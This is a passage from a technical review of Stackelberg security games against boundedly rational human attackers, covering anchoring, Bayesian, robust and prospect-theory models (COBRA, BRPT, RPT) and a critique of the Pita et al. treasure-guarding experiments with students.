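Both the linear form and the odds form give the true probability at α = 0 and 1/N at α = 1. Pita and colleagues chose the linear form because a MILP allows only linear constraints, and the odds form raises a ratio of unknowns to a power. The linear form also has some psychological support. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) starts from a model of the same shape, which adds the evidence for an event to a prior belief in equal chances. Another drawback of the odds form is that the attacker's beliefs need not add up to 1 when there are three or more assignments.

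The two forms nearly agree for moderate probabilities but disagree for probabilities near 0 or 1. At α = 0.5, the attacker perceives a real coverage of 0.7 on A as 0.60 under either form. If the guard never leaves A, the attacker's belief is 0.75 under the linear form at the same α, but 1 under the odds form for any α below 1.

### The COBRA(α, 0) program

COBRA(α, 0) assumes that the attacker chooses perfectly, given what he believes. With one attacker type, the defender solves

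```
maximise     γ
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢ = 1,   xᵢ ≥ 0
             x′ᵢ = α / N + (1 − α) xᵢ                     for every assignment i
             Σⱼ qⱼ = 1,   qⱼ ∈ {0, 1}
             0 ≤ v − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ x′ᵢ ≤ (1 − qⱼ) M              for every target j
             γ ≤ Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ + (1 − qⱼ) M                   for every target j
```

The attacker's constraint uses x′ because he acts on what he believes. The defender's payoff uses x because the real schedule determines how often the attacker meets a guard. The program has as many 0/1 variables as DOBSS and finds the same schedule when α = 0.

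In the two-target game, the attacker believes the coverage on A is x′ = α/2 + (1 − α)x, and he attacks B only if x′ is at least 0.6. At α = 0.5 this requires 0.25 + 0.5x ≥ 0.6, or x ≥ 0.7, so the defender plays x = 0.7 and gets 3 − 4(0.7) = 0.2. At α = 1 he believes the coverage is 0.5 whatever she does. He expects 1 from A and −1 from B, so he always attacks A, and she guards A with certainty and earns 2.

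| Anchoring weight α | Coverage on A | Predicted attack | Defender's value | Her payoff if he sees the schedule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SSE) | 0.60 | B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | B | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.786 | A or B | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | A | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.00 | A | 2.00 | −1.00 |

### From insuring against the error to exploiting it

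Up to α = 0.65, the defender adds coverage to A to keep the attacker away from it, just as she does with a margin. The schedules for α = 0.5 and ε = 2 are the same, because an attacker with that much anchoring prefers A unless B is actually better by at least 2. If he sees the schedule correctly after all, he still attacks B and she still gets 0.2.

When α is above 0.65, keeping the attacker away from A would take too much coverage, so the defender does better to let him go there and have the guard waiting. The margin ε never leads to such a plan, because it only adds to the attacks she must withstand. The anchoring model predicts a particular mistake, which she can exploit. At α = 1, her payoff is more than three times what she gets against a perfect attacker.

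The profit disappears if the attacker does not make the mistake. If he sees that the guard never leaves A, he attacks B, and the defender gets −1, against 0.6 from the SSE schedule and −0.14 from MAXIMIN. Her best schedule also depends on which formula describes his mistake. Under the linear form with α = 0.8, she should cover A permanently, but an attacker who follows the odds form with the same α would recognise that the coverage is permanent and attack B. Her best schedule against him covers A with probability about 0.88 and gives her 0.84.

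In a zero-sum game, the program can start exploiting the attacker's bias however small it is. In the zero-sum version of the two-target game, x = 0.6 guarantees the defender a payoff of 0. At α = 0.5, the program would choose x = 0.7, assuming that he attacks A and she gets 1. If he saw the schedule correctly, he would attack B and she would get −1.

An attacker who has seen nothing may also try to work out what the defender is likely to do, which α = 1 does not allow for. Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe her. With some probability he sees the schedule exactly, and otherwise he sees nothing and has to reason about her likely choice. If he never observes and plays the Nash equilibrium of the two-target game, he attacks A with probability only 2/7, and covering A permanently then gives the defender −0.14 instead of 2.

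A single α can also misrepresent a mixed group of attackers. Pita and colleagues considered giving each attacker type its own α but kept one value for all, since separate values would be harder to choose and human attackers may share a similar bias. But suppose half the attackers in the two-target game see the schedule exactly and the other half have α = 1. Permanent coverage of A then gives the defender 0.5 on average. If she instead plans as if every attacker had α = 0.5 and plays x = 0.7, she gets −0.4.

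### The case against Bayesian updating

Instead of assuming that the attacker anchors, the defender could assume that he starts with a prior belief about her schedule and revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Pita and colleagues decided against this partly because they judged that anchoring has more support from psychological experiments as a description of how people treat evidence. They also argued that Bayesian updating would require the defender to know which observations the attacker had made, while setting α requires only a rough idea of how many.

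The second reason does not hold in general. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, built a Bayesian model that needs only the attacker's prior and the number of observations, τ. The defender does not know what he saw, but her own schedule determines how likely each possible record is, so she can average over them. If he starts with a uniform prior over schedules and then sees assignment i on oᵢ occasions, he puts its probability at (oᵢ + 1)/(N + τ). The average of oᵢ is τxᵢ, so his average belief is

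```
(1 + τ xᵢ) / (N + τ)  =  α / N + (1 − α) xᵢ      with  α = N / (N + τ)
```

This is the linear anchoring formula. It also weakens the first reason, because a careful Bayesian with little evidence would also lean towards equal chances. It suggests how large α might be, too. In the two-target game, α is 0.5 after two observations and 0.09 after twenty. With the 56 possible assignments of three guards to eight targets, α is still 0.74 after twenty observations.

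However, the two models agree only on average, and the attacker acts on what he has actually observed. Suppose he observes the two-target game twice while the defender plays x = 0.7. Under anchoring, he believes the coverage is 0.6 and attacks B. In the Bayesian model, he believes it is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on how often he saw the guard at A. He attacks B only if he saw the guard at A both times, which happens 49 per cent of the time, so the defender expects −0.41 instead of 0.2. Her best schedule against this attacker is about 0.82, which gives her −0.12, hardly more than MAXIMIN does.

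Anchoring does make the computation easier. The exact Bayesian problem is nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a schedule that is only locally best, though An and colleagues also give an approximate version that avoids this. The number of possible records also grows quickly. With 56 possible assignments, five observations can produce nearly 5.5 million different tallies. An and colleagues also warn that a Bayesian schedule tuned to an exact number of observations could backfire if the estimate of that number is slightly off.

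Some defenders may not need either model. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, studied how much a defender loses by planning for an attacker with perfect knowledge when the attacker has in fact made only k observations. In zero-sum games the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√k. This guarantee is loose for moderate k. With one guard, one target per assignment and 100 observations, the bound is still about 0.45 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. No such guarantee exists for games that are not zero-sum, such as the two-target game. Blum and colleagues construct a non-zero-sum game where the loss comes arbitrarily close to 0.5 even for large k.

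### Anchoring and a margin together

COBRA(α, ε) plans for an attacker who misjudges the schedule and then settles for a near-best target. It replaces x with x′ in two of the COBRA(0, ε) constraints, the one that finds the attacker's best target and the one that marks the near-best targets. The defender's payoff still uses x.

The margin now applies to what the attacker believes he is giving up, so the same ε lowers the defender's value more. In the two-target game with α = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 raises the coverage on A from 0.7 to 0.75 and lowers the defender's value from 0.2 to 0. Without anchoring, the same margin lowers it by only 0.1. Anchoring halves the effect of her schedule on his beliefs, so she needs twice the extra coverage to produce the same difference.

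A margin ε also limits how far she exploits his mistake. At α = 1 he always believes that A is better than B by 2. If ε is at most 2, she can rely on him to attack A and earn 2. If ε is larger, both targets are near-best under every schedule, so she falls back to MAXIMIN, whose value is −0.14.

### Games with several moves

In many patrols, both sides move more than once. Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023), in *Sequential Stackelberg Games with bounded rationality*, extended anchoring to such games, for example one in which a guard and an intruder move from room to room in a warehouse. They apply the linear formula at every decision point. The simplest extension would treat each complete plan of movement as one assignment and spread the attacker's anchor over all plans, but they rejected this as inaccurate for an attacker who thinks about each decision separately.

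That makes the problem nonlinear. Suppose the guard makes two moves with two options each, choosing one first move with probability 0.8 and then one second move with probability 0.9. The real probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With α = 0.5, the attacker believes the probabilities are 0.65 for the first move and 0.70 for the second, so he believes the sequence has probability 0.455. The standard programs for these games have one variable for the probability of each sequence, here 0.8 for the first move alone and 0.72 for both. Multiplying out the attacker's belief produces a term with the second move's probability by itself. That probability is a ratio of two variables, 0.72/0.8, which cannot appear in a linear constraint.

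Karwowski and colleagues therefore also propose a simplified version that distorts only the last move:

```
believed probability  =  (α / Mₙ) · P(all moves but the last)  +  (1 − α) · P(all moves)
```

Here Mₙ is the number of options at the last move. Both probabilities are variables in the program, so the expression is linear. In the example it gives 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, between the real 0.72 and the fully distorted 0.455.

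They compared three MILP-based methods, which used the simplified formula, with two heuristics that could use the full one. One heuristic samples the attacker's plans at random and improves the defender's schedule against them, and the other evolves a population of schedules. Against a simulated attacker who followed the full formula with α = 0.5, the sampling method earned the defender the most and the evolutionary method came second. The two exact MILP methods earned less than the heuristics but more than a schedule that ignored anchoring, while the approximate MILP method earned less than that schedule. In the largest games, one exact method solved 17 of 75 within 200 hours and the other solved none, while the heuristics solved all 75.

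The heuristics' higher payoffs seem to come from the formula rather than from better optimisation. In an earlier version of the work, *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* (2021), all five methods used the simplified formula, and the exact methods earned the most in the games they could solve. The constraints printed in both versions also omit the factor 1 − α, which is equivalent to planning for α = 1/3 when α should be 1/2. If the code omits it too, that would explain some of the exact methods' shortfall.

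Karwowski and colleagues also had student volunteers play the attacker. Over 16 games and 1,056 plays, the defender averaged −0.137 with the schedule that ignored anchoring, −0.106 with the full formula and −0.110 with the simplified one. Neither improvement over the first schedule was statistically significant (p = 0.19 and 0.18), so the paper's claim that the results confirm the bias is too strong. The students could also see the probability of every move on the screen, so the test is weak evidence about attackers with few observations.

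### Misperception without a bias

A defender may believe that the attacker misreads her schedule but not know in which direction. Beck and Schmidt address this case in *A Robust Approach for Modeling Limited Observability in Bilevel Optimization*. In a bilevel problem, a leader's optimisation contains a follower's, as the defender's program contains the attacker's choice. The paper assumes that the follower knows only that the leader's decision lies within some set, such as a range around the true value, and that he picks the response with the best worst case over that set. The leader then plans for this cautious follower.

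Suppose the attacker in the two-target game knows the coverage on A only to within 0.1 either way. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.7, he cannot tell which target is better, but he can guarantee himself 0 by attacking each with equal probability. From x = 0.7 upwards, B is worth at least 0 to him whatever the true coverage, so he attacks B. The defender again plays x = 0.7 and gets 0.2. Assuming a margin of 2, an anchoring weight of 0.5 or an observation error of 0.1 therefore leads her to the same schedule.

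The loss from such an error can be larger. Beck and Schmidt report that the leader's costs rise by up to a third in their example, where each side has two actions. Solving the example by hand gives a rise of about a quarter, because the follower's safest mixture plays his first action with probability 1/3, not the 1/6 they report.

In a third approach, the defender assumes a probability distribution over what the attacker might believe. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, to model the attacker's beliefs about which parts of a network are protected. The defender then minimises the attacker's average chance of success. The paper proves that this never does worse than planning for the worst case, but the comparison assumes that real attackers' beliefs follow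 the distribution the defender chose.

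## The first large test: students as thieves, pirates as guards

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on people because no proof can show that real attackers settle for near-best targets or believe the guards are more evenly spread than they are. In their game, three pirates guard eight doors, and a student tries to steal the treasure behind one of them. The doors represent the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, where dog units patrol on a DOBSS schedule.

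### The game and the players

Each door has a reward and a penalty for the student and another pair for the pirates. Rewards run from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1, a scale close to the airport's. The students saw all the numbers. They played under four sets of payoffs, which Pita and colleagues call reward structures. Structure four is zero-sum. In the other three, a small departure from perfect choice hurts the pirates badly. If several doors tie for the student's best choice and the student picks one other than the door DOBSS assumes, the pirates' expected payoff can fall as low as −4.56 in structure one, −4.21 in structure two and −3.16 in structure three.

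So the experiment tests whether COBRA helps in the games it was built for, but it can't show how common such games are. Pita (2012) later conceded in a doctoral thesis, *The Human Element*, that experiments with only four to ten payoff structures may give a distorted view of how methods compare.

The students also played with four levels of information. Some chose a door without having seen the pirates. Others first watched 5 or 20 rounds, with a list of past positions beside the game so they did not have to remember them. At the last level, the screen showed the exact probability of meeting a pirate at each door.

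The pirates followed one of six schedules: DOBSS, MAXIMIN, three versions of COBRA, and UNIFORM, which makes all 56 guard assignments equally likely. Four reward structures, four observation levels and six schedules make 96 combinations, and Pita and colleagues wanted 40 plays of each. Many combinations coincide, because a student who has not observed the guards faces the same choice under every schedule. In the first series, 178 students played 2,480 games, most playing 14 each. A second series added 40 students and 480 games, for a total of 218 students and 2,960 games.

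All the participants were engineering students at the University of Southern California, about four-fifths of them men, with an average age of 22. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and took home $13.09 on average. Pita defends the use of students by citing research that finds terrorists to be psychologically normal. This addresses the worry that attackers are irrational, but someone who spends months planning an attack may still compare targets more carefully than a student playing for 15 cents a point.

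### How the parameters were set

The margin ε was 2.5 points in every game, worth 37.5 cents to a student. Pita and colleagues count three or four doors within that margin of the best one, which is right for structures one and two. But under the COBRA(0, 2.5) schedule for structure three, six of the eight doors are within it. Because they never varied ε, the experiment doesn't show whether 2.5 was a good choice or how much any result depends on it.

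The anchoring weight α was harder to set. They took α = 1 for students who had seen nothing and α = 0 for students who knew the exact schedule. For structures one and two, they used trial games against COBRA(0, ε) to find the values in between:

```
α after n observations  =  r(n, none) / ( r(n, none) + r(n, exact) )
```

Here r(n, none) is the correlation between the students' expected payoffs after n observations and after none, and r(n, exact) is the correlation between their expected payoffs after n observations and when given the exact schedule. The formula is rough because two sets of payoffs can have nearly the same average without being correlated. For structures three and four, Pita and colleagues simply picked 0.75 and 0.25.

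| Structure | No observations | 5 | 20 | Exact schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Three and four | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Bayesian average from the previous section would have given much higher values, such as 0.92 after five observations.

One version of COBRA used the α in this table, and another left out anchoring. A third always used the α for five observations, even against students who could read the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues expected this constant-α version to do badly once students knew more.

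### Structure one with the schedule revealed

It did better than anything else. In structure one, with the exact schedule on the screen, constant α earned the pirates −0.33 on average and DOBSS earned them −2.19. MAXIMIN pays between −1.63 and −1 in this structure whichever door the student picks, so the theoretically optimal schedule did worse than one that uses no model of the attacker. The expected payoffs at each door, worked out from the published payoffs and schedules, make it fairly clear why:

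| Door | Student's prize | DOBSS: student | DOBSS: pirates | COBRA(0.37, 2.5): student | COBRA(0.37, 2.5): pirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −5.00 | 1.0 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.4 | −0.97 | 0.7 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 3.1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.4 | −1.38 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 1.8 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 2.2 | −0.30 |
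| 8 | 3 | 1.4 | −4.57 | 0.5 | −3.32 |

DOBSS makes six doors equally good for the student and assumes that he will choose door 7, the best of the six for the pirates. Door 8 is just as good for him but leaves the pirates nearly 5 points worse off than door 7 does. Door 1 is worth only 0.4 less to him, about 6 cents, and is even worse for the pirates than door 8. The tie at x = 0.6 in the two-target game has the same weakness.

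COBRA gives up the small profit at door 7 and makes door 3, where a theft does little harm, clearly the best choice for the student. A student who chooses door 1 or door 8 instead now earns 32 or 39 cents less on average. Of the 40 students, 38 chose one of the five doors where the pirates' payoff is −0.30, and the pirates' average of −0.33 implies that the other two chose door 6.

Against DOBSS, only five students chose door 7. For the pirates' average to fall to −2.19, at least 12 of the 40 students must have chosen door 1 or door 8. If students had picked doors at random, the average would have been only −1.51, so something drew them to the doors that DOBSS had left exposed. Door 1 has no guard, so a student who chooses it is certain to get its single point, and door 8 has a guard only 27 per cent of the time. Both would attract a student who dislikes getting caught, though the published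 averages do not show which door students preferred.

### How often people chose as expected

Pita and colleagues also counted how often a student's choice gave the pirates at least the payoff that the program had promised them. These are the shares for structure one:

| Schedule | No observations | 5 | 20 | Exact schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 20% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| COBRA(0, 2.5) | 65% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
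| COBRA, varying α | 57.5% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| COBRA, constant α | 92.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 95% |
| MAXIMIN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MAXIMIN scores 100 per cent by construction, because the reward it predicts for the pirates is their worst case, and every door gives them at least that. But its predicted reward is only −1.63, compared with 0.39 for DOBSS and −0.36 for COBRA(0, 2.5).

The same caution applies to the other rows, since a program that predicts more doors will be right more often. DOBSS predicts a single door, which a student picking at random would choose 12.5 per cent of the time, so its prediction was about as good as a blind guess. The prediction of COBRA(0, 2.5) covers three doors, so its 65 to 70 per cent is a real success against the 37.5 per cent expected by chance. In structure three its prediction covers at least five of the eight doors, and the 60 to 75 per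 cent of students who chose one of them is about what chance would give.

### The other games

Students who had not observed the guards were easy to exploit. In structure two, COBRA with α = 1 always puts the three pirates at doors 1, 4 and 7, which hold the largest prizes, and 25 of the 40 students chose one of those doors. The pirates averaged 0.7, compared with −1.46 at α = 0. Their average rose with α in all four structures. Pita and colleagues conclude that people without information assume the guards are spread evenly. But students who went for the biggest prizes without thinking about guards would choose the same doors.

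With no observations, COBRA's lead over DOBSS was statistically significant in structures one to three (p ≤ 0.04). Its lead over MAXIMIN was also significant in structures two and three, but not in structure one (p = 0.098). At the other three levels of information, Pita and colleagues pooled structures one and two and found that constant α was significantly better than every other schedule (p ≤ 0.033).

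The zero-sum game gives the clearest evidence for anchoring, because a margin alone has no effect there. After five observations, COBRA with α = 0.75 did significantly better than all the other schedules (p ≤ 0.005). When students had more information, the same schedule did worse than DOBSS. The margin also kept the program from exploiting a weak bias, since with ε = 2.5 the zero-sum schedule stays the same until α exceeds 0.5.

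There are two reasons to be somewhat wary of the statistics. For students who had seen anything, the test compares trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest 20 per cent of results. Pita and colleagues reasonably chose it because the payoffs are few, discrete and far from normally distributed, but it discards some of the lowest results, which are the thefts a defender most wants to prevent. The test also treats the plays against each schedule as separate samples, although most students contributed to many of them.

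### Where DOBSS won, and the retest

In structure three with the exact schedule revealed, DOBSS earned −1.5, significantly better than every other schedule (p ≤ 0.036). The wide margin in COBRA(0, 2.5) probably explains much of this. With six doors to protect at once, that schedule could guarantee only −1.66, less than DOBSS earned against imperfect students.

Pita and colleagues then tried α = 0.5 in this structure with 40 new students, and COBRA earned −1.35, which they present as outperforming DOBSS. They were right to use new students, because the earlier students had chosen against other schedules. But they report no significance test for the difference of 0.15. With 40 plays each and door payoffs from −0.21 to −5 under DOBSS, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

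They had also picked α = 0.5 after seeing the first values do worse than DOBSS. Counting the second series, they tried six values of α in this structure with the schedule revealed, while DOBSS, which has no α to adjust, was tried once. The best of several noisy averages tends to look better than it is. COBRA with both parameters at zero is DOBSS, so the best COBRA setting chosen in hindsight can never do worse than DOBSS, but a defender has to choose the setting before the attack.

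The success of constant α in structures one and two is more convincing because Pita and colleagues had fixed its values beforehand and expected it to fail.

### Why a middling α worked on people who knew the schedule

In the second series, Pita and colleagues revealed the schedule to the students and tested three more values of α in each structure. An intermediate value did best in the three games that were not zero-sum, and α = 0 did best in the zero-sum one. But α = 0 should have been best in all four, because a student who can read the exact probabilities has no need to fall back on equal chances. High values did badly in every game, as expected. At α = 1 in structure two, for example, a student can see that door 2 is never guarded, and the pirates lose 10 from a theft there.

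Their explanation is that people struggle with complicated schedules. They measure complexity by what they call strategy entropy, computed from the probability pᵢ of a guard at each door:

```
strategy entropy  =  − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Entropy is highest, at 4.245, when every door has the same coverage of 3/8, and falls as coverage moves towards 0 or 1. Schedules with entropy below about 2.4 did badly because they were too predictable. Those between 2.5 and 2.85 did best, and Pita and colleagues suggest choosing α to keep the entropy in a middle-to-high range.

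The entropy explanation does not fit Pita and colleagues' own main result. In structure one, the DOBSS schedule has an entropy of about 2.87 and the constant-α schedule about 2.81, yet DOBSS earned −2.19 and constant-α earned −0.33. COBRA(0, 2.5), with an entropy of about 3.4, also beat DOBSS. The rule may still help in choosing among COBRA schedules, but Pita and colleagues derived it from the same four structures and did not test it on a fifth.

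People may discount the probabilities they are shown, as if they still partly believed the chances were equal. Pita and colleagues lean towards this view, but a later experiment by Karwowski and colleagues found no significant gain from planning for it.

Another possibility is that students ignore small prizes. Without anchoring, COBRA puts about 7 per cent coverage on each of doors 1 and 6 in structure one, to push them out of the margin. At α = 0.37, the program assumes that students already imagine guards there, so it moves that coverage to other doors. The change helps just as much if students ignore doors 1 and 6 because the prize is only one point.

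Or α may have been compensating for a badly chosen ε. Raising α to 0.5 in structure three cuts the number of doors that seem near-best from six to four and raises the payoff COBRA can guarantee from −1.66 to −0.89. A smaller ε without anchoring might have had a similar effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it varied only α.

### Running times

Pita and colleagues timed the programs on games with eight and ten doors, three guards and up to eight attacker types. They averaged each time over 20 payoff structures and stopped any run that took longer than 20 minutes. MAXIMIN averaged at most 0.054 seconds. In the largest games, DOBSS, COBRA(0, ε), and COBRA with ε = 2.5 and α = 0.25 all reached the 20-minute limit. With α = 0.75, COBRA finished in 327.5 seconds on average.

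Solvers split the problem into branches by fixing the 0/1 variables to 0 or 1, and drop any branch that cannot contain the best solution. Anchoring speeds this up because the schedule has less influence on what the attacker believes, which leaves fewer branches to search. In structure two with α = 0.75, he always believes that a door's coverage is between 0.28 and 0.53. Door 5, with its prize of 1, then seems worth at most −0.1 to him, and door 4, with its prize of 10, at least 3.6. No schedule can bring door 5 within 2.5 points of the best, so the solver can rule it out at once. With α = 0, he may believe coverage is anything from 0 to 1, and either door might seem better to him.

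## Attackers who weigh losses and probabilities unevenly

In the treasure game, some students who could see the DOBSS schedule still chose poorly guarded doors with small prizes. A person who hates losing might do that every time, and so might one who overrates a small chance of meeting a guard. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes both habits. It replaces each payoff with a subjective value and each probability with a decision weight. Under the theory, people choose the option with the highest weighted total of these values, called its prospect.

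### Felt values and decision weights

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, apply the theory to an attacker who can see the schedule:

```
felt value:       V(C) = C^ρ               if C ≥ 0
                  V(C) = −θ (−C)^σ         if C < 0
decision weight:  π(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)
prospect of t:    π(xₜ) · V(his penalty at t)  +  π(1 − xₜ) · V(his reward at t)
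```

C is the outcome measured from a reference point, which separates gains from losses. Yang and colleagues set the reference point at zero. If the exponents ρ and σ are below 1, each additional point gained or lost matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The factor θ represents loss aversion. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, explains its usual value of 2.25 by the finding that losses hurt a little more than twice as much as equal gains please.

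If δ is below 1, the attacker gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With δ = 0.6, a 5 per cent chance has a weight of 0.13, a 50 per cent chance 0.42 and a 95 per cent chance 0.78. The weights of "guard" and "no guard" generally add up to less than 1.

| Parameter | What it governs | Standard | Fitted to security games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | curve for gains | 0.88 | 1.0 |
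| σ | curve for losses | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| θ | loss aversion | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| δ | decision weights | 0.64 | 0.6 |

The standard values come from general psychological experiments. To fit their own values, Yang and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had each play the attacker in 35 games. They then tried 320,000 combinations of the four parameters and kept the one that correctly predicted the most choices.

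The two settings differ more than they appear to in the table. Under the standard setting, the attacker values a penalty of 10 at −17.1 and a reward of 10 at 7.6. Under the fitted setting, he values them at −8.8 and 10, so he is loss-averse only for penalties below about 7. The fitted ρ of 1.0 is also the upper limit of the range that Yang and colleagues searched, so a higher value might have fitted better.

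### The two-target game with the fitted parameters

The rewards of 6 at A and 4 at B keep their values, because ρ = 1. The penalty of 4 at A feels like −2.2 × 4^0.6 = −5.05, and the penalty of 6 at B like −2.2 × 6^0.6 = −6.45. With coverage x on A and 1 − x on B, the prospects are

```
attack on A:   6 π(1 − x) − 5.05 π(x)
attack on B:   4 π(x) − 6.45 π(1 − x)
```

The attacker is indifferent between A and B when π(x)/π(1 − x) = 12.45/9.05 = 1.375. The two weights share a denominator, so their ratio is (x/(1 − x))^0.6. This gives x/(1 − x) = 1.375^(1/0.6) = 1.70, and x ≈ 0.63. If he breaks the tie by attacking B, the defender gets 3 − 4(0.63) ≈ 0.48, compared with 0.6 against a perfect attacker. If she keeps the SSE schedule of x = 0.6, he strictly prefers A and she gets −2.

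In this game, felt values alone would lower the indifference point to 0.58, because they increase the penalty at A by a quarter and the penalty at B by only 7 per cent. Decision weights alone would raise it to 0.66. They compress the odds exactly as the odds form of anchoring does when there are two guard assignments, with δ = 0.6 corresponding to α = 0.4. The reason to add coverage to A is therefore much the same as with an anchored attacker, and has little to do with a fear of losses.

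With the standard parameters, the indifference point is 0.636 and the defender's value is 0.46.

### BRPT: a curve made of straight segments

Yang and colleagues compute the schedule with a program called BRPT, for Best Response to Prospect Theory. It works directly with each target's coverage, which is possible when any guard can stand at any target. Let m be the number of guards, and let Pₜ and Rₜ be the attacker's penalty and reward at target t. The defender solves

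```
maximise     γ
subject to   Σₜ xₜ ≤ m,   0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1
             Σₜ qₜ = 1,   qₜ ∈ {0, 1}
             0 ≤ v − π(xₜ) V(Pₜ) − π(1 − xₜ) V(Rₜ) ≤ (1 − qₜ) M    for every target t
             γ ≤ Uᵈ(t) + (1 − qₜ) M                               for every target t
```

This approach uses the DOBSS idea with prospects in place of expected payoffs. The payoffs are known, so the defender can calculate the felt values V in advance. But the weighting function π applies to the unknown coverage, and it bends one way for small probabilities and the other way for large ones, so the problem is neither linear nor convex.

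BRPT replaces the curve with five straight segments. They meet at breakpoints c₀ = 0 < c₁ < … < c₅ = 1 and have slopes b₁ to b₅. The program splits each coverage into five pieces, one per segment:

```
xₜ = xₜ₁ + … + xₜ₅,     0 ≤ xₜₖ ≤ cₖ − cₖ₋₁
π(xₜ) ≈ b₁ xₜ₁ + … + b₅ xₜ₅
zₜₖ (cₖ − cₖ₋₁) ≤ xₜₖ,    xₜ,ₖ₊₁ ≤ zₜₖ,    zₜₖ ∈ {0, 1}     for k = 1, …, 4
```

The last line makes the segments fill in order. Segment k + 1 must stay empty unless zₜₖ = 1, which is allowed only when segment k is full.

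Without this rule, the solver could fill the segments in any order and would start with the steepest, which would overstate the weight. For example, with δ = 0.6, five segments of length 0.2 have slopes of about 1.30, 0.53, 0.50, 0.66 and 2.01. A coverage of 0.63 should fill the first three segments and 0.03 of the fourth, for a weight of 0.49. Filling the steepest segments first would give 0.81 instead. The program would then greatly overestimate how much the attacker fears the guard at A and would put too little coverage there.

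The program splits 1 − xₜ in the same way, because its weight does not follow from the weight of xₜ. Each target therefore needs nine binary variables, eight for ordering and one for the attacker's choice. With eight targets, the total is 72, compared with eight in DOBSS.

Yang and colleagues report an approximation error of at most 0.03. Segments of equal width would miss the curve by up to 0.11 near full coverage, so the breakpoints have to be closer together at the ends. Even an error of 0.03 is not negligible, because if the errors at x and 1 − x had opposite signs, they could move the calculated indifference point in the two-target game by more than 0.05, whereas prospect theory itself moves it by only 0.03. More segments would reduce the error but require more 0/1 variables.

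### RPT: a margin measured in prospect

A second program, RPT (Robust-PT), adds the worst-case margin of COBRA(0, ε) to BRPT, but measures it in prospect instead of expected payoff. In the two-target game, each extra 0.01 of coverage on A widens the gap between the targets by 0.2 in expected payoff but by only about 0.12 in prospect, so the same ε makes RPT more cautious than COBRA. With ε = 1, COBRA sets x = 0.65 and guarantees 0.4, while RPT with the fitted parameters sets x = 0.714 and guarantees 0.14. Yang and colleagues used ε = 2.5, a quarter of the largest possible reward. At that margin, RPT returns the MAXIMIN strategy in this game, while COBRA still sets x = 0.725.

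### Attackers who avoid risk to an unknown degree

A defender may know that her opponent dislikes risk but lack the data to fit four parameters. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites studies that found terrorist groups, including Al Qaeda, to be risk-averse. This finding applies to the planners, who have limited resources, not to the individuals who carry out the attacks.

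In one model, the attacker evaluates each payoff through a function that is strictly increasing, concave and equal to 0 at 0. Concavity, the usual definition of risk aversion, means that each further point matters no more than the last. The defender does not know the function, so she considers every function that meets these conditions, including the linear one of a perfectly rational attacker. A target belongs to the possible attack set if at least one of these functions makes it the attacker's best choice. The robust schedule maximises the defender's lowest expected payoff over that set.

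Qian and colleagues model an attacker who uses the true probabilities and avoids risk with both gains and losses. Their model therefore does not cover the attacker in prospect theory, who takes risks to avoid losses and distorts probabilities.

One of their examples shows how much the guarantee can matter. A single guard protects two targets. The attacker gains 1 at target 1 or 2 at target 2 if he finds it unguarded, and loses 1 if caught at either. The defender gains 1 for stopping him, loses 1 if he succeeds at target 2, and loses far more, say 10, if he succeeds at target 1. The SSE covers target 1 with probability 0.4, which gives an attacker who chooses perfectly an expected payoff of 0.2 at either target. A risk-averse attacker prefers target 1, where he succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the defender's expected payoff is then −5.6.

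The robust schedule splits the guard's time evenly between the two targets. The attacker faces the same risk at both, so if he prefers a larger reward to a smaller one, he attacks target 2 whatever his attitude to risk, and the defender gets 0. MAXIMIN would guarantee her only −0.69. Against a perfect attacker, the robust schedule gives her 0.2 less than the best schedule would.

In the running two-target game, however, the same guarantee is no improvement on MAXIMIN. The attacker's penalty is 6 at B and 4 at A. Unless the guard always stays at A, some attacker in the assumed set dreads the extra two points of penalty so much that he avoids B. The defender must allow for him because the set has no upper limit on risk aversion. She could do better with an estimate of how risk-averse her opponent could plausibly be.

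| Planning model | Coverage on A | Defender's value | Her payoff if he attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice (SSE) | 0.600 | 0.60 | −2.00 |
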